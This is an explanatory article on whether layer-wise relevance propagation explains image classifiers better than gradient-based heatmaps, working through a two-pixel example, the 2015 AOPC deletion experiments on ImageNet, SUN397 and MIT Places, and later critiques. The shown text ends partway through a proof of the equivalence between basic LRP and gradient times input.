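# Do relevance-based heatmaps explain image classifiers better than gradient-based ones?

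## What a classifier heatmap shows and how gradients and relevance propagation produce one

A heatmap, or attribution map, gives every pixel or region of an image a score for its importance to an image classifier's output for one class. Software usually displays the scores as colours over the image, with warm colours for high scores. The procedure that computes the scores is called an attribution method. Engineers use heatmaps to check what a classifier relies on. For instance, a network that reads tissue slides may have learned an image artefact that happens to correlate with the diagnosis, and a heatmap can reveal this before the network causes harm. Researchers have also built attributions into procedures that correct vision models and steer language models. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that known defects of heatmaps can carry over into those procedures.

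Gradient-based methods compute a heatmap from the slope of the classifier's output with respect to each pixel. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which instead divides the output itself among the pixels. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) compared LRP with the plain gradient and with deconvolution, an older technique, and concluded that LRP was better suited to explaining a network's decisions. Later experiments gave conflicting evidence on how far that conclusion holds.

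The 2015 comparison used three collections of photographs. The version of ImageNet used in the 2012 recognition challenge (ILSVRC2012) has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals. SUN397 sorts photographs of scenes, such as kitchens or beaches, into 397 categories. MIT Places is a much larger collection of scene photographs.

### From pixels to a class score

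A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which process the numbers in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies values from the layer below by learned weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. A neuron is active when its sum is positive. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, so an edge produces the same response wherever it appears. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the grid of values, often by keeping only the largest value in each small window.

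The last layer outputs a score for each class, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. A softmax function can then turn the scores into probabilities. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the scores rather than the probabilities, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

The gradient of a class score f is the list of its partial derivatives, ∂f/∂xᵢ, one for each input value xᵢ. Each derivative is the rate at which f changes when xᵢ changes slightly and every other input stays fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in one pass from the output back to the pixels. During this pass, an active ReLU leaves the backward signal unchanged and an inactive one sets it to zero.

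A network with two "pixels" and no biases is large enough for the methods to disagree:

h₁ = ReLU(3·x₁ − 0.5·x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2·x₂)

f = h₁ + h₂

For the image x = (1, 4), neuron h₁ has the value 3 − 2 = 1 and neuron h₂ has the value 8. Both are active, and f = 9.

### Change and contribution

"Importance" can mean how much a small change to part of the image would raise or lower the score, or how much that part contributes to the score the image actually got. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) phrase these as "what makes this image more/less a car?" and "what makes this image a car?"

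The answers differ in the two-pixel network. Adding 0.1 to x₁ raises f by 0.3, while adding 0.1 to x₂ raises it by only 0.15, so f is more sensitive to x₁. But 8 of the 9 points come from h₂, which depends only on x₂.

Bach and colleagues' main objection to the plain gradient is that the slope at an image has no direct relationship to how high the score is there, and can point towards a nearby peak of the score and away from the decision boundary, where the classifier would be undecided. The objection is sound when the aim is to learn what a score consists of, but it doesn't apply when the aim is to learn what to alter, as when an engineer looks for small adjustments to a material that a model predicts to be weak. It also doesn't establish that any particular way of dividing up the score is right.

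### Methods built on the gradient

Sensitivity analysis takes the size of the gradient and drops its sign:

Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Simonyan and colleagues called the result a saliency map. For a colour image, they kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Montavon and colleagues square the derivatives instead, so the values add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep f is rather than its value. In the two-pixel network, both neurons are active, so ∂f/∂x₁ = 3 and ∂f/∂x₂ = −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, which gives the heatmap (3, 1.5).

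On photographs such maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced the derivatives for one pixel along a very short path, from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classified every image on the path correctly, but the derivatives swung widely. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times and average the gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x + δₖ

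Each δₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues preferred the look of maps with noise at 10 to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. In the two-pixel network, σ = 0.5 switches h₁ off in about a quarter of the noisy copies, and the averaged gradient is roughly (2.2, 1.6). Smoothing narrows the gap between the two pixels' values, but the map still shows how the output would change if each pixel changed.

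Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel:

Gᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. For the two-pixel network, the scores are (1·3, 4·1.5) = (3, 6). This ranks x₂ first, whereas sensitivity analysis ranks x₁ first using the same two derivatives. The new scores also add up to 9, the network's output. Montavon and colleagues show that the scores always add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases, because multiplying such a network's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

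Multiplying the gradient by the photograph gives every black pixel a score of zero if zero encodes black. Smilkov and colleagues note that the heatmap for a black ball on a white background would therefore omit the ball, even if the classifier recognised it correctly. The multiplication can also copy the photograph's own edges into the map, making it look sharper although the gradient contains no such edges.

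A further difficulty is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input, even though x is the only possible cause of the rise. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′, often an all-black one, to the actual image:

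IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + t·(x − x′) dt

For the saturated function, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and x gets a score of 2 · 0.5 = 1, which is the function's whole rise. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

The scores depend on the baseline. In the two-pixel network, a baseline of (0, 0) gives (3, 6) again, because both neurons stay active along the whole line. A baseline of (1, 0) gives (0, 6), because x₁ equals its baseline value and so scores 0. The method needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations per image.

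Deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ from the plain gradient only in how they handle a ReLU. Deconvolution, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), blocks the backward signal wherever it is negative, whether or not the neuron was active. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal if the neuron was inactive or the signal is negative. The resulting pictures can be very crisp, but both methods discard negative evidence, and neither produces scores that add up to the output. On the two-pixel network, both match the plain gradient, (3, 1.5), because both neurons are active and both backward signals are positive.

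### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the class score as the relevance of the output neuron and moves back one layer at a time. Let aᵢ be the value of neuron i and wᵢⱼ the weight from i to a neuron j in the layer above. The contribution of i to j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢ·wᵢⱼ, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j. The basic rule divides the relevance Rⱼ in proportion to the contributions, and neuron i collects its shares from every neuron it feeds:

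Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A ReLU leaves relevance unchanged, and a max-pooling layer sends it to the position that held the maximum. Without biases, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare this property, called conservation, to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

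In the two-pixel network the computation runs as follows:

1. The output has relevance 9. Its contributions are 1 from h₁ and 8 from h₂, so h₁ gets 1 and h₂ gets 8.
2. The contributions to h₁ are 3 from x₁ and −2 from x₂, with sum 1. Dividing the relevance of 1 in that proportion gives 3 to x₁ and −2 to x₂.
3. The only contribution to h₂ comes from x₂, which gets all 8.
4. The totals are 3 for x₁ and −2 + 8 = 6 for x₂.

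The heatmap (3, 6) equals gradient times input, and Shrikumar and colleagues proved that this equality holds generally in networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. Most of the difference between LRP and gradient times input in such networks therefore comes from LRP's other rules.

The epsilon rule deals with a numerical fault. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the shares become enormous. A small positive constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero:

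Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The constant ε absorbs some relevance, as biases do in networks that have them, so relevance is only approximately conserved. With ε = 1, exaggerated to make the effect visible, the output passes 0.9 to h₁ and 7.2 to h₂. After the next layer, the pixels hold (1.35, 5.5), a total of 6.85 out of the output's 9.

Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of *Playing the Network Backward*, with the stabilizer left out, the alpha-beta rule is

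Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, zᵢⱼ⁻ is the size of the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are their sums over all inputs of j. In the 2015 papers, β is negative, so the setting α = 2, β = −1 in Samek and colleagues is α = 2, β = 1 in this notation. With that setting, h₁ would turn a relevance of 1 into 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Because h₂ has no negative contributions to offset the doubling, it turns 8 into 16 and conservation fails, unless the software treats such neurons as a special case.

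Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Its justification comes from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and slopes there. Finding a suitable point for a whole deep network is hard, so the method performs a simple expansion for each neuron. In the two-pixel network, h₁ and h₂ again receive 1 and 8 from the output. Only x₁ contributes positively to h₁, so x₁ gets the 1, and x₂ gets the 8 from h₂. The heatmap is (1, 8).

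The difference between (3, 6) and (1, 8) comes entirely from h₁, where x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes −2. The basic rule assigns each input its own contribution, while the z-plus rule assigns only the net value of 1, all of it to x₁. Both rules are defensible, but with the z-plus rule and a positive class score, no pixel can count as evidence against the class.

A compromise is the gamma rule, which Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, recommend for the convolutional layers near the image. It gives positive weights extra influence:

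Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢ·(wᵢⱼ + γ·wᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ·(wₖⱼ + γ·wₖⱼ⁺)] · Rⱼ

The gamma rule is the same as the basic rule when γ = 0 and, for non-negative inputs, approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows. With γ = 1, the contributions to h₁ count as 6 and −2, and the heatmap is (1.5, 7.5). Many users of LRP combine rules, for instance gamma in the lower layers and epsilon higher up, and transformers need further rules for their attention layers. An experiment on LRP therefore tests a specific choice of rules for each layer.

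Conservation alone rules out few heatmaps. The map (4.5, 4.5) also adds up to 9, yet it contains no information about the network. Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs according to the size of each contribution, regardless of sign. In h₁, that would give x₂ a positive score of 0.4 even though x₂ lowered the neuron's value.

Sundararajan and colleagues raised a deeper objection. Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have different wiring, and LRP may then assign them different heatmaps. Gradients cannot differ in this way. The two-pixel network is a case in point. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), the same function f is also

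f = 3·x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + ReLU(0.5·x₂ − 3·x₁) + ReLU(2·x₂)

with both pixels wired directly to the output as well. At (1, 4) the positive contributions to the output are now 3 from x₁ and 8 from the last neuron, and the z-plus heatmap moves from (1, 8) to about (2.5, 6.5). The basic rule still gives (3, 6). How much this counts against LRP depends on the purpose. To someone who cares only about what the classifier does with an image, the difference is an artefact. Someone who studies how one trained network arrives at its score may want the wiring to matter.

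LRP is much faster than integrated gradients because it needs only one backward pass. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues measured about 204 heatmaps per second for LRP and 5.8 for integrated gradients on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 weight layers.

### Why a heatmap has no answer key

Another way to score a pixel is to remove it and see how much the network's score changes. Setting x₁ to zero in the two-pixel network lowers the score from 9 to 8. Setting x₂ to zero instead reduces h₂ to zero but raises h₁ to 3, so the score falls to 3.

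| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Gradient times input; basic LRP; integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| LRP, epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 1.35 | 5.5 | 6.85 |
| LRP, gamma rule, γ = 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Fall in score on setting the pixel to zero | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Removing pixels does not establish which heatmap is correct either. The two falls add up to 7 because x₁ and x₂ interact inside h₁, and zero is only one of many values that could represent a missing pixel. Even though every weight of this network is known, no single heatmap is correct until someone decides what the scores should mean.

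ImageNet labels each photograph with its class, so a real classifier's answers can be checked, but it includes no correct heatmaps for checking explanations. Samek and colleagues observe in the review that to draw a correct heatmap, an expert would already have to know how the network decides. An outline of the object is no substitute, because a classifier may rely on the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients for a picture of a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf. The classifier might have relied on the leaf, or the method might have highlighted it by mistake. They could think of no empirical test that would distinguish errors in the method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the image, so they argued from axioms instead.

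The literature distinguishes a heatmap's faithfulness, or how well it reflects what the classifier used, from its plausibility, or how sensible it looks to people. Samek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a handwritten "3". A heatmap that covers the whole digit looks reasonable, but it does not show which strokes tell a 3 from an 8. They prefer a map that highlights the middle bar and the empty space on the left, and they commend it for matching human intuition, which is again a judgement of plausibility.

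It is also a mistake to dismiss a heatmap because it is ugly. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckle in gradient maps could be accurate, if scattered pixels are central to the network's decision. Their evidence for SmoothGrad could not rule this out. They inspected 200 random images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object, so a method that only outlined objects neatly would have done well. Testing whether a heatmap is faithful to the classifier requires changing the classifier or its input. The 2015 comparison destroyed the regions that each heatmap ranked highest and recorded how fast the class score fell.

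## The 2015 comparison on SUN397, ImageNet and MIT Places

Samek and colleagues posted their comparison in September 2015, two months after the paper that introduced LRP. A longer journal version followed in 2016. All five authors had also worked on the LRP paper, so they were testing their own method. They wanted a measure of heatmap quality that did not depend on whether a heatmap looked right to a person.

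### Removing the most relevant regions first

Bach and colleagues had already tested heatmaps by removing the highest-scoring pixels first, on images with binary pixels that they flipped one at a time. For colour photographs, Samek and colleagues removed small square regions instead. For one image, the deletion test runs as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for the class that the classifier predicts, and rank the regions from the highest score to the lowest.
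2. Fill the top-ranked region with random colours and run the classifier on the damaged image.
3. Leave that damage in place, fill the region ranked second, and run the classifier again.
4. Continue for L removals, each time recording the score of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

The name for this order is "most relevant first", or MoRF. If a heatmap has found the regions that the classifier depends on, the score should drop steeply at the start. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop:

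AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩, with k running from 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, and f is the class score. The angle brackets stand for the average over all images in the dataset. A higher AOPC is better.

Suppose a class score starts at 10 and three removals guided by one heatmap lower it to 6, 4 and 3. The drops from the starting score are 0, 4, 6 and 7, so the AOPC is 17/4 = 4.25. With a second heatmap, the score falls to 9, 7 and 3. The drops are 0, 1, 3 and 7, and the AOPC is 11/4 = 2.75. Both sequences end at 3, but the first heatmap has the higher AOPC because it ranked the regions whose removal lowers the score most earlier.

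The same calculation works for the two-pixel network of the previous section, with removed pixels set to zero. Sensitivity analysis removes x₁ first, so the score goes from 9 to 8 to 0 and the AOPC is 3.3. Every version of LRP removes x₂ first, so the score goes from 9 to 3 to 0 and the AOPC is 5. The LRP heatmaps (3, 6), (1, 8) and (1.35, 5.5) all get the same AOPC because it depends only on the ranking of the regions, so it can't be used to check whether the sizes of the heatmap values are right.

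A deletion test can also undervalue a region that has a substitute elsewhere in the image. If a photograph shows two dogs and either one is enough for the class "dog", destroying one of them may hardly lower the score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examined three criteria for faithfulness in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*: how far the score drops when one deletes the features that an explanation selects, how far it drops when one keeps only those features, and how well the explanation's scores predict the effect of changing the input. They showed that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. A heatmap with a high AOPC does well on something close to the first criterion, but it could still do badly on the others.

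Researchers still use the metric. For instance, *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) adapts it to check LRP heatmaps for transformers that classify recordings of brain activity.

### Networks, images and settings

Samek and colleagues took 5,040 photographs from each collection. They used the first 5,040 images of ILSVRC2012 for ImageNet. They used only SUN397 images whose categories are also labels in MIT Places, because one classifier had to handle both scene collections.

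Samek and colleagues used both classifiers as other researchers had trained them, without modification. One was the ImageNet reference model that came with Caffe, a deep learning software package. The creators of MIT Places had trained the other on 2,448,873 images in 205 categories. Both networks use the same 2012 architecture, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below.

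The regions measured 9 × 9 pixels and did not overlap. Each covered 0.157% of the image, so 100 removals replaced 15.7% of it. Samek and colleagues chose this size because it let them alter a substantial part of the image in 100 steps and roughly matched the size of the networks' filters. Computing time limited both the number of steps and the number of images. Two configurations of the test took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

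They filled each region with pixel values drawn at random from a uniform distribution. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. A more realistic infill would need a model of what photographs look like, and that model's assumptions could bias the result. Because a single draw of noise might lower the score unusually much or unusually little, they repeated each sequence ten times. This comes to about five million classifier runs for each heatmap setting on each dataset.

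Samek and colleagues tested two versions each of sensitivity analysis and deconvolution. One version combines a pixel's three colour channels by taking the largest absolute value, and the other by taking the square root of the sum of squares. They tested three versions of LRP, using the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 and with ε = 100, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. They took these LRP settings from Bach and colleagues without tuning them. As a baseline, they also removed regions in random order.

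### How the three methods scored

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second and significantly outperformed random order. Sensitivity analysis came last. It did worse than random order on SUN397, but on MIT Places, with the same classifier, it beat random order at least during the first removals.

Samek and colleagues attribute the failure on SUN397 to the classifier's training on MIT Places images, which differ from the SUN397 photographs. Training does little to control the slope of the class score far from the training images, and LRP and deconvolution depend less on that slope. The explanation is plausible, but two datasets are not enough to confirm it, because they may also differ in other ways, such as how photographers framed the scenes.

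LRP's results also depended on its settings. With ε = 100, the epsilon rule did much better than with ε = 0.01 and slightly better than the alpha-beta rule. In an appendix to the journal version, Samek and colleagues added ε = 1, which did better still. They suggest that the stabilizer ε is necessary but that a very large value suppresses small contributions that matter.

The appendix also repeats the test with regions of 1 × 1, 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 19 × 19 pixels. The epsilon rule came first at every size, which is good evidence that LRP's lead did not depend on the 9 × 9 grid. Deconvolution kept its second place, ahead of sensitivity analysis, only with regions of 9 × 9 pixels or larger. Samek and colleagues point out that deconvolution heatmaps contain many patterns that look like the network's filters, which measure 11 × 11 pixels. Destroying a region about as large as a filter disrupts the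 filter's response, but destroying a single pixel barely affects it.

The published curves are averages over thousands of images, which can hide large differences between images. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested AOPC itself on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. They ranked four heatmap methods separately on each of 10,000 test images. They then measured how consistent the rankings were across images with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. After 100 removals, alpha was 0.13 with random colours as the infill and 0.37 with the dataset's mean colour. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable.

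When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours, they also found that sensitivity analysis scored higher than deep Taylor decomposition, the method behind LRP's z-plus rule. This shows that a method related to LRP can score lower than the plain gradient on the same metric, but it does not overturn the 2015 ranking on photographs, because their network was small and they removed single pixels. Even where LRP scores best on average, it may not give the best heatmap for a particular image.

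### Comparing scores across datasets

All the heatmap methods outperformed a random removal order by a wider margin on ImageNet than on SUN397 and MIT Places. Samek and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a cluttered scene contains evidence for the class almost everywhere, so random removals also destroy some of it, whereas the background of an object photograph matters less.

They also concluded that the ImageNet heatmaps were better, because their AOPC was higher. This does not follow. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed that the highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking could achieve depend on the model and the input. They give an example with two linear models that each add up four inputs, all equal to 1:

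f₁ = 0.2·x₁ + 0.3·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ + 0.4·x₄

f₂ = 0.1·x₂ + 0.7·x₃ + 0.2·x₄

Both models output 1, and for a linear model the true contribution of each input is known. Removing the inputs of f₁ in the correct order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.9. Like Edin and colleagues, these averages leave out the zero drop before any input is removed. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, and f₂ scores higher only because it relies mostly on fewer inputs. In experiments with language models, Edin and colleagues found that the best achievable AOPC on one dataset averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another.

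The ImageNet and scene results come from different networks and different photographs, so their AOPC values have different limits. Comparing heatmap methods within one dataset is more reliable, because the limits for a given image and network are the same for every method. Rescaling the scores to those limits cannot change which method scores highest on an image, but it could change the average ranking by giving some images more weight than others.

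The same problem affects a smaller experiment in the 2015 paper, in which Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and computed AOPC at several stages of training. AOPC rose with the network's accuracy, and they suggested that heatmap quality might one day help to assess a network without labelled test images. However, a better-trained network usually gives its predicted class a higher score, so the score has further to fall. AOPC could therefore have risen even if the heatmaps had not become more faithful.

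### File size and entropy

Samek and colleagues used complexity as a second measure of heatmap quality. They argued that a good heatmap highlights only the relevant regions, so it should contain little noise and compress well. They saved the heatmaps as PNG files, which keep every detail, and as JPEG files, which discard some fine detail, then compared the average file sizes within each format.

| Average file size in KB | LRP | Deconvolution | Sensitivity analysis |
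|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PNG | 154 | 164 | 177 |
| SUN397, PNG | 154 | 166 | 183 |
| MIT Places, PNG | 155 | 167 | 183 |
| ImageNet, JPEG | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| SUN397, JPEG | 14 | 20 | 25 |
| MIT Places, JPEG | 14 | 20 | 25 |

LRP heatmaps were the smallest on every dataset and in both formats, and this held for almost every individual image. They also had the lowest entropy. The entropy of an image measures how widely its pixel values are spread across the possible brightness levels:

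H = −Σᵥ pᵥ · log₂ pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of pixels with brightness v. Entropy is 0 for a uniformly grey picture and 8 bits for one that uses 256 levels equally often. Shuffling the pixels of a heatmap leaves its entropy unchanged, so entropy does not measure whether the highlighted pixels form a coherent shape. File size does depend on the arrangement, because compression exploits similarities between neighbouring pixels.

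Neither measure involves the classifier. A heatmap that marks the same small disc in the centre of every photograph would compress extremely well but contain no information about the network. Conversely, if a network relies on a texture spread over the whole image, a faithful heatmap has to be complicated. Complexity can therefore be at most an auxiliary criterion, which is what Samek and colleagues call it. The journal version omits the table of average file sizes but keeps plots of the file sizes and the entropy results.

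The complexity results also cover only one of the three LRP settings, the alpha-beta rule, whereas the epsilon rule had the highest AOPC. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) gives "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps" as the attraction of the alpha-beta rule. Researchers already favour this rule for its sharpness, so it is likely to do well on complexity, which measures sharpness.

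Later work has treated complexity and faithfulness as separate properties. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 heatmap methods using 20 metrics, three of which measure complexity. They found that SmoothGrad made heatmaps notably less complex without substantially improving their faithfulness. They also noted that all three complexity metrics treat each pixel independently and therefore favour methods that highlight the fewest individual pixels. They expected LRP to rank well for that reason. Methods that highlight one compact blob ranked as more complex, even though their heatmaps looked cleaner. MATLAB's entropy function, which Samek and colleagues used, also ignores the position of pixels.

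Low complexity does not guarantee that a heatmap is useful to people either. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports an experiment on whether heatmaps help people understand a classifier. The heatmaps did not help on ImageNet, and differences in their complexity could not explain why.

### The argument for LRP over sensitivity analysis

Samek and colleagues also gave reasons to expect LRP to do better. Their main argument rests on the difference between what would change a classifier's score and what contributed to it. In their example, a photograph of a scooter in a street, the gradient is large on parts of the empty road because painting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score for "scooter", even though the empty road did not lead the classifier to predict "scooter".

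*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) gives a similar example, in which sensitivity analysis would highlight yellow flowers because they hide part of a rooster.

The difference is easiest to see in a linear classifier, f(x) = Σₚ xₚ·wₚ, where xₚ measures how strongly a feature is present at position p. The natural way to divide the score among positions is to give each one its own term, xₚ·wₚ. Sensitivity analysis instead gives each position |wₚ|, which is the same for every image, so a feature with a large weight gets a high heatmap value even in an image that does not contain it.

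This argument helps explain the experimental result, but it also limits what we can conclude from it. Filling a region with noise is a large change in no particular direction, whereas a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity analysis targets "a slightly different problem". A test that made tiny changes in the best direction would favour the gradient by construction. The 2015 experiment shows that sensitivity analysis is a poor guide to the regions whose loss most harms classification, but it gives no reason to doubt the gradient as a description of small changes.

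Another argument is that gradients are strongly local. An inactive ReLU blocks the backward signal, so a gradient heatmap can change abruptly when a neuron switches on or off. In the two-pixel network with x₂ = 4, neuron h₁ switches off when x₁ falls below 2/3, and the gradient jumps from (3, 1.5) to (0, 2). The z-plus heatmap does not jump, because the relevance that passes through h₁ shrinks smoothly to zero as h₁ does.

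Samek and colleagues list this continuity as an advantage of LRP, but not every LRP rule has it. Basic LRP jumps at the same point, from (2, 6) to (0, 8). The epsilon and alpha-beta rules in their experiment avoid the jump, although the heatmap still changes steeply when ε is very small.

They also value LRP for separating evidence for a class from evidence against it, and for conservation, which makes it meaningful to total the scores over part of an image or over many images. *Analyzing and Validating Neural Networks Predictions* (Binder, Samek and colleagues, 2016) describes a practical use. Researchers compared the relevance inside and outside the outlined objects and found that an older type of classifier recognised boats mainly by the water around them. Heatmaps also showed that it identified many horse pictures by a copyright tag.

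Samek and colleagues had helped to invent LRP, but they correctly point out that their test does not favour it by presupposing conservation. Multiplying every score in a heatmap by ten would violate conservation but leave the ranking, and therefore the AOPC, unchanged. They also suggest that the set-up put LRP at a slight disadvantage, because LRP's original design assumes that a score of zero means maximum uncertainty, while in a classifier with many classes the neutral score is probably above zero.

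The test does not depend on conservation, but it is still not neutral, because destroying a region is much closer to the question that LRP addresses than to the one that a gradient addresses. The signs of the scores also matter. Destroying a region that counts against the predicted class can raise that class's score. LRP can give such regions negative scores and rank them last, while sensitivity analysis drops the sign and may rank them near the top. Part of LRP's lead could therefore come from having signed scores, which other methods also have.

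### The GoogLeNet repeat and the missing comparisons

In their 2017 paper, Samek and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on GoogLeNet, a deeper network with a different architecture. They again used the first 5,040 images of ILSVRC2012, 9 × 9 regions and uniform random noise, but compared only LRP and sensitivity analysis. This time they plotted the score as a fraction of its starting value. It fell much faster when they used LRP to choose the regions.

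The repeat shows that LRP's lead over sensitivity analysis extends beyond the 2012 architecture. It is otherwise a weak replication, because two of its three authors had worked on the original and it used the same images, infill and kind of test.

The paper also includes a test on text, which changes more of the experimental design. The researchers used a network that sorted 4,154 newsgroup posts by topic, and deleted words by setting their input values to zero. They then measured the network's accuracy instead of its score. Accuracy fell faster when they used LRP to choose the words. This makes it less likely that LRP's advantage depends entirely on random noise, although a result on text cannot establish this for photographs.

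Both experiments used only one kind of infill for photographs. Images full of random patches are unlike anything the networks saw in training, so a drop in score may partly reflect the unfamiliar noise rather than the loss of evidence. Samek and colleagues knew that the damaged images would be unnatural and regarded this as part of the test, but Binder and colleagues suggested combining the procedure with more advanced infills, such as blending a replacement smoothly into the photograph.

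Both experiments also used old convolutional networks, designed between 2012 and 2014, and simpler LRP settings than the composites that specialists later recommended. Newer networks might change the ranking, and better LRP rules might widen LRP's lead.

The most serious gap is that the comparison included only one gradient-based method, sensitivity analysis, which discards both the sign of the gradient and the value of the pixel. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did not yet exist in 2015. By the time of the GoogLeNet repeat, Shrikumar and colleagues had described gradient times input, which keeps the sign and the pixel value, but the repeat did not include it.

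## When relevance propagation and gradient times input give the same heatmap

The 2015 comparison left out an obvious method, gradient times input. In a ReLU network, this method gives the same heatmap as LRP's basic rule, and almost the same one as the epsilon rule with a very small ε. Shrikumar and colleagues published the first proof in 2016, working from the formulas in the 2015 paper. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) gave another proof later that year. Müller had helped invent LRP, so the result came from one of its inventors as well as from people with a rival method. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to other activation functions and tested several methods on photographs.

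### Why the scores coincide in a ReLU network

Let neuron j have the sum zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢ·wᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is its bias, and the value aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ). The proof assumes that ε is negligible and that zⱼ, the denominator in the LRP rule, includes the bias. It starts at the output and works down:

1. The output neuron has relevance f. The derivative of f with respect to itself is 1, so the neuron's relevance equals its value times its derivative.
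2. Suppose the same holds for every neuron j in some layer, so that Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. The basic rule then gives neuron i in the layer below the relevance Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ.
3. Rearranging gives Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂f/∂aⱼ.
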